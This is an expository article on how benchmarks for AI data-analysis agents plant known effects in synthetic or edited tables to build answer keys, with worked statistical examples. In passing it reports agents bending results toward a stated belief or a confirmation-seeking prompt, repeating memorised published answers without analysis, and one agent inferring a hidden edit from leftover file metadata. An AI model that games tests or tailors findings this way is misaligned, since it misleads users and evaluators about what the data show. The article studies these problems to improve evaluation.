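# Synthetic datasets with planted effects as ground truth for data-analysis agents

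## Why an answer key has to be planted

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code on a supplied dataset and then reports what it found. Such agents are hard to test because, for most real datasets, nobody has a list of the correct findings. Some benchmark authors therefore make part or all of a dataset themselves. They write a relationship into the data, called a planted effect, and keep a hidden record of it, called the answer key. They then compare the agent's report with the answer key.

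In a typical session, someone loads a table of shops, one row per shop, with columns for daily sales, current discount and whether the shop offers a loyalty card, and asks what drives sales. The agent prints a few rows, counts the missing values, fits a regression, gets an error message, fixes the code and runs it again. Some minutes later it returns a page of prose whose main finding is that shops that discount by more than 10% sell about three more items a day. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents this same setup, with a table, a question and a Python tool that keeps the table in memory from one piece of code to the next.

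"Three more items a day" is an effect size, the amount by which the outcome changes. The report will usually add a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if discounts had no effect and only chance were at work. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "significant". The user can't tell from either number whether the headline is true. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) points out that a p-value takes the chosen analysis as given. The p-value therefore carries no information about other analyses that the agent could have run, or ran and dropped.

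### Sound analyses of real data disagree

Experts who analyse the same table may not agree on an answer that could serve as the key. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found significant bias and nine did not. When 73 teams later tested whether immigration lowers public support for social policy, the analytical choices that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

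Agents have made this kind of study easy to repeat. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading records for one stock-market fund. When testing whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. That choice accounted for 95% of the variance between agents. Both figures may well be true, since the question didn't specify which volume to measure, and the dollar value of trading can rise while fewer shares change hands.

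Analyses can still disagree when the quantity is fixed in advance. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, fixed it for three datasets, then collected 4,946 runs from four language models under five prompts. A separate AI auditor threw out a third of the runs as invalid. Among the rest, estimates of how watching television news relates to political consistency still ranged from negative to positive. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that found the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the most sceptical one. Part of that gap came from models following instructions, because the confirmation-seeking prompt ordered them to maximise the evidence by whatever means. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the verdicts only modestly.

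Miao and colleagues told each agent to analyse the data rigorously and added one paragraph stating a belief, for instance that immigration erodes the welfare state or that it does not. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one as its headline result. Across four questions (immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenage mental health, gut bacteria and body weight), agents with opposing beliefs reported different, often opposite, results from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them, so expert review of the finished reports would have accepted opposing conclusions.

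As a control, Miao and colleagues reshuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link with welfare attitudes, and ran the agents again. The two camps' average estimates still differed, by 0.008 compared with 0.020 on the real survey. Any agent that reported an effect in the shuffled data, in either direction, was wrong. We can say so only because the researchers had set the correct answer themselves, whereas nobody can say which camp was wrong on the real survey.

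In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex twenty times each on the same immigration question and got estimates mostly close to those of human teams. A prompt that gave the agent an anti-immigration outlook changed its methods but did not shift the overall estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the result of Miao and colleagues. The difference in study design may explain this, since an agent that must pick one headline model out of a hundred has more room to favour a belief than one judged on all its estimates together. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared support rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly moved. A test of the estimates alone would have missed this, so the written finding needs checking as well.

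Agreement among many runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which covers six models, reports that output differs even between runs with identical settings. But an agent can also be consistent and biased, as Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues warn in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), where one agent consistently answered "yes" to the soccer question over a hundred runs. Gao and Xiao found that agents can reach agreement by copying. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports shrank the spread by 80 to 99% within the groups of measures that converged, mostly through copying. On trading volume, the agents copied in both directions: 87% of those measuring dollar volume switched to counting shares, while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars.

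That leaves the traditional method of having an expert work out each answer by hand, which is expensive and prone to mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two scientific benchmarks that had already gone through human review. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified one data file but the reference solution read another. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, specialists re-reviewed 50 tasks and had to revise the question, the answer or both in 17.

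### Right answers without analysis

Even with a correct answer key for a real dataset, a high score might not show that an agent can analyse data, because the agent may remember the answer. Bertran and colleagues found that some pilot runs repeated the published soccer result without analysing the file. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses agents to reanalyse published finance papers but includes no test that could distinguish recall from independent analysis.

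An agent can also guess effects from general knowledge, such as that discounts increase sales or that smoking causes illness, even when the data are new. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) is a benchmark with 351 planted effects in freshly generated tables. A language model that couldn't run code recovered 33% of them, compared with 39% for Claude Code, which could run code without limit. Planting effects therefore provides an answer key and prevents agents from relying on memory of the original findings, but it still rewards guessing when the planted effects are ones that everybody expects.

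### A rule for 1,000 shops

A small example shows what the author gains. Take 1,000 shops. A generator, the program that produces both the dataset and its answer key, gives each shop a discount between 0 and 20%, spread evenly, and computes its daily sales from one rule:

sales = 50 + 3 × (discount above 10%) + noise

The bracket equals 1 if the shop's discount is above 10% and 0 otherwise. The noise is a random number drawn separately for each shop, with a standard deviation of 5. The generator also fills the loyalty-card column by coin toss, and the rule does not use that column. The agent receives the table but not the rule, which the benchmark's author keeps.

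If three reports come back, the author can grade them by intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value in every shop and recomputing sales from the rule.

| Report | Intervention | Change the report implies | Change under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts above 10% add 3 sales a day | Set every discount to 8%, then to 12% | +3 | +3 |
| Discounts above 15% add 2 sales a day | Set every discount to 12%, then to 18% | +2 | 0 |
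| A loyalty card adds 4 sales a day | Remove every card, then give every shop one | +4 | 0 |

The loyalty-card claim is plausible but invented. The 15% claim is more instructive because correct arithmetic leads to it. The 250 shops with discounts above 15% sell 53 items on average. The other 750 average 51, since 250 of them have discounts between 10 and 15% and also sell 53. The gap is 2, and with this much noise its p-value would typically fall far below 0.001. On a real table, the claim would look well supported. An agent that went on to split the discounts into four equal bands would see averages near 50, 50, 53 and 53, and would correctly place the jump at 10%.

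Benchmarks summarise such grades as precision, the share of reported effects that are correct, and recall, the share of planted effects that the agent reported. An agent that reported all three claims would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. If it reported only the 15% claim, it would score zero on both, at least under a strict grader. Recall alone is easy to inflate because an agent can list fifty guesses in the hope that one is correct.

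A missed effect should count against the agent only if the table contained enough data to give a good chance of detecting it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. With 1,000 shops, the power to detect a difference of 3 is practically 1. With 40 shops, 20 on each side of the 10% line, a standard comparison of averages would reach significance a little less than half the time, so even a faultless analyst would often miss the effect. Whoever plants an effect can calculate the power beforehand, because they choose the effect size, the noise and the number of rows.

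So far the generator has assigned discounts at random, but real shopkeepers do not. Suppose that half the shops are large, that large shops sell 10 more items a day whatever their discount, and that 80% of large shops but only 20% of small ones discount by more than 10%. Size is now a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Shops with discounts above 10% now outsell the rest by 9 items a day, but only 3 of those come from the discount. The other 6 come from size (10 items times the difference between 80% and 20%).

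To keep track of this, the author needs a fuller record with three equations, each with its own noise: one for size, one that computes the discount from size, and one that computes sales from both. A set of equations that computes every variable from its causes plus noise is called a structural causal model. To intervene on the discount, the author replaces its equation with a fixed value, leaves the equation for size unchanged, and recomputes sales. Raising the discount from 8% to 12% in this way gives the true answer, 3.

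*Searching for What Matters* relies on generated data because a table of past observations doesn't let anyone change a variable and see what happens. A real chain of shops could learn what its discounts do by changing them in randomly chosen shops, but that experiment would settle only one claim, and an agent free to report anything will soon make another. With the structural causal model that generated the data, the dataset's creator can test any claim about the model's variables, including claims that nobody foresaw.

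### Parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration

Statisticians were planting known answers in data long before there were agents to test. They usually test an estimator, a procedure that turns data into a number, and the simplest check is called parameter recovery. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer on models of learning, gives an example. The researcher invents a virtual participant with a learning rate of 0.2 and an "inverse temperature" of 3 (a measure of how consistently the participant picks the better option), simulates that participant's choices, and fits the model to them as if they came from a person. The fitted values should be close to 0.2 and 3, a comparison that isn't possible with a real participant, whose true values are unknown.

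*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is often cited as a guide to parameter recovery, which checks whether an analysis can recover the known parameters used to simulate a dataset. Later studies have refined the method in ways that also matter for testing agents. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* drew its simulated parameters from distributions fitted to real participants, so that the check covered values that occur in actual behaviour. A benchmark that plants only enormous effects doesn't show whether an agent can find effects of realistic size.

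One successful recovery proves little, since a bad method can be lucky and a good one unlucky. Even a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes. Simulation-based calibration answers this by repetition. It applies to Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a distribution of parameter values held plausible before seeing data) and return a posterior (the distribution after seeing them). The steps are these:

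1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with that value.
3. Run the method on the dataset and take, say, 99 draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true value, which gives a rank from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the method works, every rank is equally likely and the plot is flat. A pile-up at both ends means the method understates uncertainty. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) set out this form of the procedure as an improvement on a 2006 proposal by Cook, Gelman and Rubin. It also notes that a flat plot indicates only that the computation is correct, not that the model suits the real world.

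*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared out. Real data on this subject come with "no answer key", so Nowak first wrote a synthetic population with hidden preferences and generated 5.6 million sessions from it. The model passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had specified in advance, though by Nowak's own account two of them are weaker than their titles suggest. The model has not yet been trained on real participants' answers, so the result shows that it can recover preferences of the kind Nowak planted, but not what people actually prefer.

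Data-analysis agents are harder to check than estimators. A researcher checking an estimator has already specified the relevant variables and the form of their relationship, and only has to compare the estimate with the true value. An agent has to find the variable, the form and the threshold itself, and it answers in prose.

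## Adding a known effect to a real table

The table of 1,000 shops contained only what its generator put in it. Injection instead starts from an existing table, usually a public one, and changes just enough of it to create one known effect. The other columns keep their correlations, outliers and mix of numbers and categories.

Statisticians call such a dataset a plasmode. *Missing Data in Randomized Clinical Trials for Weight Loss* describes a plasmode as generally a real dataset obtained or manipulated so that some aspect of the truth is known. For that study, researchers took 12 trial datasets and shuffled the column recording each patient's treatment. This preserved the outliers and the pattern of dropouts, but the shuffled treatment could have no effect on weight, so any effect a method found was an error.

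Statisticians usually plant an effect by replacing the outcome. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) describes how they draw rows from a real dataset, keep the input columns and compute a new outcome from an equation they choose. They then know everything that influences the new outcome, but the real relationships between the inputs and the old outcome may be lost. An injector can instead add the effect to the old outcome, which preserves those relationships, though they remain unknown.

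### From public table to reference answer

SleuthBench, the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, mostly plants effects by adding to the existing outcome. It uses six public tables, each cut to 1,000 rows. They cover bike rentals, motorway traffic, house values in California, house sales in King County, energy use in the steel industry and machine failures. The machine-failure table is itself synthetic, but the other five are real. Each table has a target, the outcome column that the questions are about, and the other columns are features.

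A table is paired with a question template, a reusable specification of the pattern to create, the types of column it needs, the wording of the question and the form of the answer. Construction then takes three steps:

1. An injector edits a copy of the table, using a fixed seed for its random choices, and records exactly what it changed.
2. A validator measures the edited table and rejects it if the effect is missing or ambiguous.
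3. A deterministic function (the same input always gives the same output) computes the reference answer from the edited table and the edit record.

The agent receives the edited table and the question. No one has to label the answer by hand, and the model under test is not used to compute it.

Each edited table contains one injection, but several questions can share it, so 14 injectors are enough for 17 templates. Six tables and 17 templates allow 102 combinations, and 70 of them passed the compatibility checks and the validator. Each of the 70 has a question worded in two ways, one in statistical terms and one in business terms. For an inverted U, the statistical version names the shape and asks which feature has it and where the peak lies. The business version asks which column has a "sweet spot". The agent learns from either wording that the effect exists, so its task is narrower than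 that of an analyst asked only what drives sales.

### Eight kinds of faulty data

Analysts with a new table look for faults in the data and then model how the features affect the target. Jia and colleagues based their two families of templates on these steps. Eight templates concern data quality.

| Template | What the injector changes | What the agent must return |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-row indicator | Corrupts some target values and adds a yes/no column marking those rows | The marker column |
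| Conditional anomaly indicator | Rewrites 5% of target values so that they stay within the observed range but are surprising given similar rows; adds a true marker and placebo markers | The true marker |
| Conditional bad rows | Makes a few target values unusual given the row's other values | The row numbers |
| Category target outlier | Shifts the target up or down for one category | The category |
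| Underpowered group evidence | Adds a column with a common group A and a very rare group B, leaving the target alone | Whether the evidence is enough to tell the groups apart |
| Semantic missing label | Replaces some category values with a label such as "Unknown" | The label |
| Target-dependent missing label | Renames the categories, then moves rows from one end of the target's range into an extra, neutral-looking one | The extra category |
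| Unreliable feature | Adds noise to the target that grows along one numerical column | The column |

The category outlier imitates a real pattern in records of pneumonia patients, where those with asthma died less often than the others. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues attributed the difference to earlier intensive care and more aggressive treatment.

The eight templates require very different amounts of analysis. An agent can find a category called "Unknown" by listing the categories, and it can easily spot a column that marks bad rows if the table has no other yes/no column. The conditional anomaly template adds placebo markers so that the agent can't identify the true marker this way. They flag the same share of rows as the true marker, so the agent has to work out which flagged rows are actually odd.

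In *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent must work around planted faults to answer a question about something else. Experts supplied 53 clean tables, each with a question, and wrote 260 functions that insert missing values, placeholder values, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions between columns into at most 10% of the rows. Each function returns the damaged table, which the agent receives, and a "recovered" table, from which a program computes the correct answer.

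The correct answer has to be calculated from the recovered table, as an example with three taxi rides from the paper shows. The rides cost $18.50 for 5.3 miles, $25.00 for 8.2 miles and $28.75 for 7.0 miles, so the mean of the three fares per mile is $3.55. If the injector replaces the last fare with −1, an analyst who carelessly includes that value gets $2.13, and one who drops the impossible fare gets $3.27. No analyst can recover the original $3.55 because the true fare is no longer in the table, so every competent analyst would be marked wrong if the answer key still listed it.

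### Nine effects on the target

The other nine SleuthBench templates concern how features contribute to the target. Jia and colleagues describe these edits in words, so the formulas below are illustrations, the simplest that fit the descriptions. Here *y* is the target before the edit, *y′* is the target after it, and *x* is the chosen feature. *A* and *B* are conditions that equal 1 when true and 0 when false, and the remaining letters are numbers that the benchmark's author sets.

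| Injection | Illustrative formula | What the agent must return |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted U | *y′* = *y* + *h* − *k*(*x* − *c*)² | The column and the peak |
| Plateau | *y′* = *y* + *b* × min(*x*, *t*) | The column and the threshold |
| V-shape | *y′* = *y* + *b* × abs(*x* − *c*) | The column |
| XOR over median splits | *y′* = *y* + *a* if exactly one of two features is above its median, otherwise *y* − *a* | The pair of columns, or the direction of the effect (two templates) |
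| Two conditions | *y′* = *y* + *pA* + *qB* + *rAB* | The pair of columns (three templates) |
| Permutation | Shuffle *x* among the rows and leave *y* alone | The column |

How strong an edit must be depends on the table. The V-shape template uses a feature along which the target already steadily rises or falls. Suppose the target rises by 2 for each unit of *x*, and the edit adds *b* × abs(*x* − *c*). With *b* = 1, the slope is 1 to the left of *c* and 3 to the right, so the target still rises on both sides. With *b* = 5, the slopes are −3 and 7, so the target falls until *c* and then rises. A planted plateau would not level off on the same table, because the planted part is flat beyond the threshold but the real slope of 2 continues.

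The two-condition formula covers three templates, which differ in the signs of their coefficients. With *p* = *q* = 2, each condition alone raises the target by 2. If *r* = 3, the two together raise it by 7, more than the sum of their separate effects (positive synergy). If *r* = −7, the two together lower it by 3 (antagonistic reversal). In a compensatory reversal with *p* = 4, *q* = −2 and *r* = 5, condition *B* lowers the target by 2 on its own but raises it by 3 when *A* also holds. All three templates use the same business question, about which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together. The question is vague enough that a real interaction elsewhere in the table would also be a fair answer.

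Permutation turns a feature into noise by shuffling its values across rows. The column keeps its mean, spread and outliers but loses its link to the target, except for chance correlations, which are typically around 0.03 with 1,000 rows. It also loses its links to every other feature. If an injector shuffled the living areas in a housing table, some six-bedroom houses would have the floor space of a studio flat, and an agent could notice this without looking at prices. The weight-loss study avoided this side effect because its trials had assigned treatments at random, so the treatment column had no systematic link to the patients' starting characteristics.

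### Measuring the peak of an inverted U

Suppose that, in a table of bike rentals, the average number of rentals is 4 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. An injector adds an inverted U centred on 20 °C:

rentals′ = rentals + 200 − 0.5 × (temperature − 20)²

The edit record contains the column name, "temperature", and the centre, 20. But rentals in the edited table peak at 24 °C, because the real upward trend is still there. The average is 280 at 20 °C, 288 at 24 °C and 280 at 28 °C. If the target already has slope *m*, the peak moves from *c* to *c* + *m*/(2*k*), which here is 20 + 4/(2 × 0.5) = 24.

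SleuthBench accepts numerical answers within 5% of the reference. If the reference were the injected centre of 20 °C, answers from 19 to 21 °C would pass and the correct answer of 24 °C would fail. Jia and colleagues therefore take only the column name from the edit record and calculate the peak from the edited data. Their answer function fits two smooth curves to the data, finds the highest point of each and averages the two locations. If the curves peaked at 23.4 and 24.2 °C, the reference would be 23.8 °C, and answers from about 22.6 to 25.0 °C would pass.

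This reference answer still depends on the choice of curves. The top of an inverted U is nearly flat. In the example, moving one degree from the peak lowers average rentals by only half a bike, so in noisy data another reasonable curve could easily peak more than 5% away. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) similarly notes that one arbitrary amount of smoothing can produce an apparent U-shape where another does not. Averaging two curves should make the answer less sensitive to either one, but an agent that uses a third could name the right column and still miss the peak.

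The usual test for U-shapes and inverted U-shapes can also mislead an agent. It fits a parabola and checks whether the curvature is statistically significant. Simonsohn showed that this test can give a positive result for a curve that flattens without turning down, such as a logarithm, so an agent could mistake a plateau for an inverted U. Simonsohn's alternative fits one line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values, and requires both slopes to be significant and to have opposite signs.

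Measuring the effect in the finished table also protects against faulty injection software. Karim (2026), in *When bad adjustment looks good*, examined Plasmode 0.1.0, an R package that takes patient records, draws a new treatment for each patient and is supposed to generate the outcome from that treatment. Karim first repaired a fault that had given patients one another's treatment probabilities, then requested an effect of 0.693 on the log-odds scale (a doubling of the odds). In the finished data, the treatment column the package returned had an effect of only 0.017. The package had attached the planted effect to the patients' original treatments, where it measured 0.696.

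The package gave no warning and listed a true effect of 11 percentage points. A benchmark that used this figure as the ground truth would have marked every analyst who correctly found no effect as wrong. A trial run with a planted effect of zero would not have exposed the fault, since a zero effect looks the same in both columns. SleuthBench takes the column name from the edit record, which could introduce the same kind of error, but its validator catches this by measuring whether the effect is really in that column.

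### Why an XOR effect is invisible one column at a time

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Take the traffic table and suppose that an injector adds 200 vehicles when exactly one of month and temperature is above its median, and otherwise subtracts 200. If the 1,000 rows fall evenly into the four cells, the average changes are:

| | Temperature below median | Temperature above median | Average |
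|---|---|---|---|
| Month below median | −200 | +200 | 0 |
| Month above median | +200 | −200 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The injection changes every row by 200 vehicles, but the changes cancel out when an agent compares warm rows with cold rows or late months with early ones. The agent can find the effect only by splitting the rows by both columns at once.

This works even when the two columns are correlated. Suppose 350 rows are below both medians, 350 are above both, and each mixed cell has 150. The average change is then −80 for both early and late months, so the difference between them is still zero. Splitting at the median guarantees this because, with half the rows on either side in each column, the two matching cells are always equal in size, and so are the two mixed ones. Ties at the median, which are likely in a column with only 12 months, make the balance approximate. With correlated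 columns, a finer plot can still show a trace of the effect. Very warm and very cold rows fall mostly in the matching cells, so their vehicle counts drop on average, while the average change for rows near the median temperature is about zero. This leaves a faint arch in the plot.

Geneticists have long used such effects to test their search methods. *GAMETES* (Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues, 2012) presents software that generates disease models in which two genetic sites predict an illness jointly but neither does alone. In the simplest example, a person falls ill exactly when one of the two sites, but not both, carries two different variants. Half the population has two different variants at each site, so knowing one site leaves the risk at 50%. In a more realistic example, the risk ranges from 14.7% to 92.8% across the nine combinations of genotypes but averages 61.4% for every genotype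 at either site. Urbanowicz and colleagues regard models of this type as the worst case for detection because no single site helps predict the illness.

Without a lead, an agent has to search pairs of features and needs a sound way to rank them. A table with 12 features has 66 pairs. In one SleuthBench case on the traffic table, the planted pair was month and temperature, but GPT-5.6 Luna compared several measures of interaction and chose weather description and month. Those two columns have 28 and 12 distinct values, which makes 336 possible combinations, or about three rows for each in a table of 1,000 rows. Averages of three rows differ widely by chance, and Jia and colleagues suggest that this may have made the pair look strong.

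The template for the direction of an XOR effect asks whether raising the second feature increases or decreases the target when the first feature is above its median. In the table above, the change goes from +200 to −200, so the answer is "negative". If the injector always used the same sign, an agent could learn to give that answer without opening the table.

### What stays in the table

An injector that edits only the target leaves the features' types, missing values, skewed distributions and correlations with one another unchanged. Those correlations can make it hard to tell which feature carries the planted effect. Public bike-rental data, for example, include both the air temperature and the "feels-like" temperature, which rise and fall together, so an inverted U planted on one will show up on the other. The answer key lists only one of them, so the validator has to reject the table if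 the data don't clearly distinguish the two.

*InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, has much less of this competition. It borrows the column structure of real business software but fills the tables with synthetic entries, 500 per dataset. To plant a trend in how long support staff take to resolve incidents, it uses the formula

resolution time = 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the data)

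and fills columns such as incident category by random sampling from lists of plausible values. A column filled in this way has no relationship with the outcome except by chance, so it offers the agent few false leads.

Agents can also detect an edit from traces of the original data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edit files of gene activity in single cells, for example by moving a gene's activity from one cell type to another so that the correct answer changes. During development, one of their agents inferred such an edit from an old file name stored in the header of a compressed file. The files also contained precomputed summaries that still described the original data. Zhang and Li now make each edit in every copy of the measurements within a file, recompute the reference statistic and save all versions, including the unedited one, with the same program.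 SleuthBench instructs its agents not to open any files, including those that hold the answers, which is a weaker safeguard than keeping those files off the machine.

The main drawback of injection is that the answer key is incomplete. Bike rentals, for example, already depend on the hour and the weather, and the record of edits doesn't list those relationships. SleuthBench can still grade its agents because each question asks for one planted pattern. Its answer key would be of little use for judging an open-ended report on what drives rentals, because many of the findings could be true but missing from the key.

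Injection also leaves the causes of the original outcome unknown. In the bike example, the author can calculate how the planted term changes between 20 and 25 °C, but not how many bikes people would really rent if the weather were five degrees warmer. A confounder such as school holidays may explain part of the real trend.

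## Generating a whole dataset from a hidden model

Injection leaves most of a real table unexplained. An author who generates the whole dataset from a structural causal model writes every relationship in it, so any claim about its columns has a known answer. Generation takes five steps:

1. Choose a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and no loops.
2. Give each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus noise.
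3. Draw values for the root variables, which have no causes in the graph.
4. Compute the other variables in an order that puts causes before their effects.
5. Release the table and hide the graph, the equations and the noise.

### A drug that seems to lengthen hospital stays

Suppose that a generator creates 1,000 hospital patients from four rules.

| Variable | Rule |
|---|---|
| Severity | Half the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill |
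| Drug | 75% of severe and 25% of mild patients get it |
| Specialist visit | 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients get one |
| Days in hospital | 4 + 8 × (severe) − 2 × (drug) + noise |

Severity is the only root variable. It affects both who gets the drug and how long patients stay, so it is a confounder. The specialist visit is a decoy variable, which correlates with the outcome but has no effect on it.

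To create one patient, the generator first tosses a coin for severity, and this patient is severely ill. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the drug. The number is 0.31, which is below 0.75, so the patient gets the drug. The draw for the specialist is 0.86, which is above 0.80, so the patient doesn't see one. The noise is 0.7, so the patient stays 4 + 8 − 2 + 0.7 = 10.7 days.

Over all 1,000 patients, the average stays come out close to these:

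| | With the drug | Without the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 days (375 patients) | 12 days (125 patients) | −2 |
| Mild | 2 days (125 patients) | 4 days (375 patients) | −2 |
| All | 8 days | 6 days | +2 |

The drug shortens every stay by two days, but patients who get it stay two days longer on average. Severe illness adds eight days to a stay, and 75% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 25% of untreated ones, so the raw difference is off by four days. The specialist is a decoy with no effect on length of stay. Patients who saw the specialist still stay 4.2 days longer on average (9.1 days versus 4.9), entirely because more of them are severely ill. An agent that ranked columns by their correlation with the outcome would put the specialist above the drug.

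Language models make errors of this size. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test on 11 datasets from a known generator. Given only a prompt, a model produced 20 effect estimates that did not correlate with the true effects. It became reliable only inside a structured workflow.

An agent that has the severity column can compare patients of the same severity and will find the correct effect of −2 days. If the author withholds that column, the agent can at best compare patients with the same specialist status, and the drug still appears to add 0.8 days. Another model with the same arrows, in which the drug really does add 0.8 days, would produce exactly the same three columns. The drug's effect is therefore no longer identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not reveal it. The author still knows that the effect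 is −2 days and that no agent could have worked this out.

A generator that always uses similar equations can leave patterns in the data that reveal the answer. Suppose each variable in a chain equals the previous one plus noise with variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the columns by variance reveals the causal order. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover causal graphs, uses 1,000 generator settings to avoid such patterns. The settings cover 10 families of graphs, 16 of equations and 15 of noise distributions, with 10 to 100 variables. Before release, a program checks that each graph has no loops, that the equations run, and that no variable is degenerate.

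### Hypothesis trees in DiscoveryBench

The synthetic half of *DiscoveryBench* (2024) is an early version of this method. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and two partner institutions first extracted 264 tasks from published studies. Replicating the analyses took up to 90 person-hours per dataset and often failed. In one search of a public research archive, the researchers looked at 785 entries, shortlisted 14 and could use three. They then used language models to help generate 903 more tasks in 48 domains.

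Each synthetic task starts from a hypothesis tree. The language model picks a domain, such as ancient architecture, and writes a hypothesis with a target variable. The target becomes the root of the tree, so the root is the final effect, unlike in a causal graph, where a root has no causes. The model then invents the columns that determine the target and writes a line of Python that computes the target from those columns. Some of the columns get causes of their own in the same way, until the tree is as tall as the researchers want.

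In an example from the paper, a galaxy's visibility depends on its distance and colour, and its colour depends on its size and the density of its stars. To fill a table of such galaxies, a program draws random values for distance, size and density, then computes colour and finally visibility. It also adds distractor columns from outside the tree, then adds noise to some values and deletes others.

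Hiding columns in the middle of the tree makes a task harder. If the table includes colour, the agent needs only one step to explain visibility. Without colour, the agent has to connect visibility directly to size and density. Each task has a difficulty level from 1 to 4, based on the number of steps between the target and the columns the agent can see. The question leaves out one part of the hypothesis for the agent to supply, which may be the variables, their relationship or the context in which it holds.

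These trees avoid confounding, the main difficulty of the hospital example. If the program draws the starting columns independently and each column feeds into only one other, no two columns have a common cause, so a raw comparison gives the right direction. The distractors are also easier to dismiss than the specialist visit, because they come from outside the tree and correlate with the target only by chance.

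Adding the noise at the end also makes it act as measurement error, which flattens the relationship that an agent sees. In a structural causal model, noise in a galaxy's size would carry over into its colour, but in DiscoveryBench the program computes the colour before it distorts the recorded size. If the errors vary as much as the true sizes do, a regression on recorded size gives only half the slope in the Python expression. A grader that required the original slope would mark a competent analysis wrong.

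### OpenHypBench's 351 mechanisms

*Searching for What Matters* introduced OpenHypBench in October 2026, a benchmark with confounders and decoys throughout. It consists of 15 tables, each with 1 million to 10 million rows and 53 to 65 visible features. On average, each table contains about 23 planted mechanisms, from seven families. The agent gets a table and the name of a yes/no outcome, such as whether a customer leaves or a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, and has to find the causes without being told how many there are.

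| Family | Planted pattern | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The outcome changes once a variable passes a cut-off | 30 |
| Non-monotone | The effect changes direction along the variable's range | 47 |
| Derived feature | A combination of columns, such as a ratio, has the effect | 50 |
| Interaction reversal | A second variable reverses the direction of the effect | 71 |
| Subpopulation | The effect exists only in one group | 57 |
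| Simpson's reversal | The overall association and the association within groups have opposite directions | 47 |
| Mediation | The variable acts through an intermediate one | 49 |

The drug's effect in the hospital example is a Simpson's reversal. An agent that looked only at overall averages would miss it, and one that tested the existing columns one at a time would miss a derived feature.

The columns of each table come from a public dataset on census data, e-commerce, education, finance or health. The researchers kept the columns' names, meanings, data types and marginal distributions (how the values of each column are spread, regardless of the others), but wrote a new causal structure and generated new rows. A relationship that holds among real American households may therefore be absent from the table based on census data, in which case an agent that reports it from memory would be wrong.

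A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed at least three mechanisms for each family. It was given the column descriptions, the outcome and four examples, but no rows. The researchers kept the mechanisms they could write as a precise claim with five parts: the variables, the form of the relationship, its direction, the population it applies to and its size. For example, one claim is that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the probability of leaving by six percentage points for all customers. The prompt asked for plausible mechanisms, which helps explain why a model that couldn't run code still recovered a third of them.

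Each mechanism becomes a small causal graph, and the researchers merge these graphs into one model for the whole table. Graphs that make sense separately may conflict when merged. If income affects debt in one graph and debt affects income in another, the merged graph has a loop, so there is no way to compute every cause before its effects. Before generating any data, a program rejects models that contain loops, refer to missing variables, or do arithmetic on categories.

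The finished model then generates the rows by drawing root variables from the public dataset's marginal distributions and computing the rest in order, so all the mechanisms act in the same table. Decoys share a cause with a variable that affects the outcome, as the specialist visit does, but do not enter the outcome equation. Null variables are independent of everything else.

With a million rows, an agent can use a significance test to screen out null variables but not decoys. If half of all customers leave, the difference in leaving rate between two halves of the table has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A decoy that shifts the apparent rate by half a point would be five standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a million. More rows would make the p-value even smaller. To rule the decoy out, the agent has to find the shared cause and adjust for it.

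### Stories that match the graph

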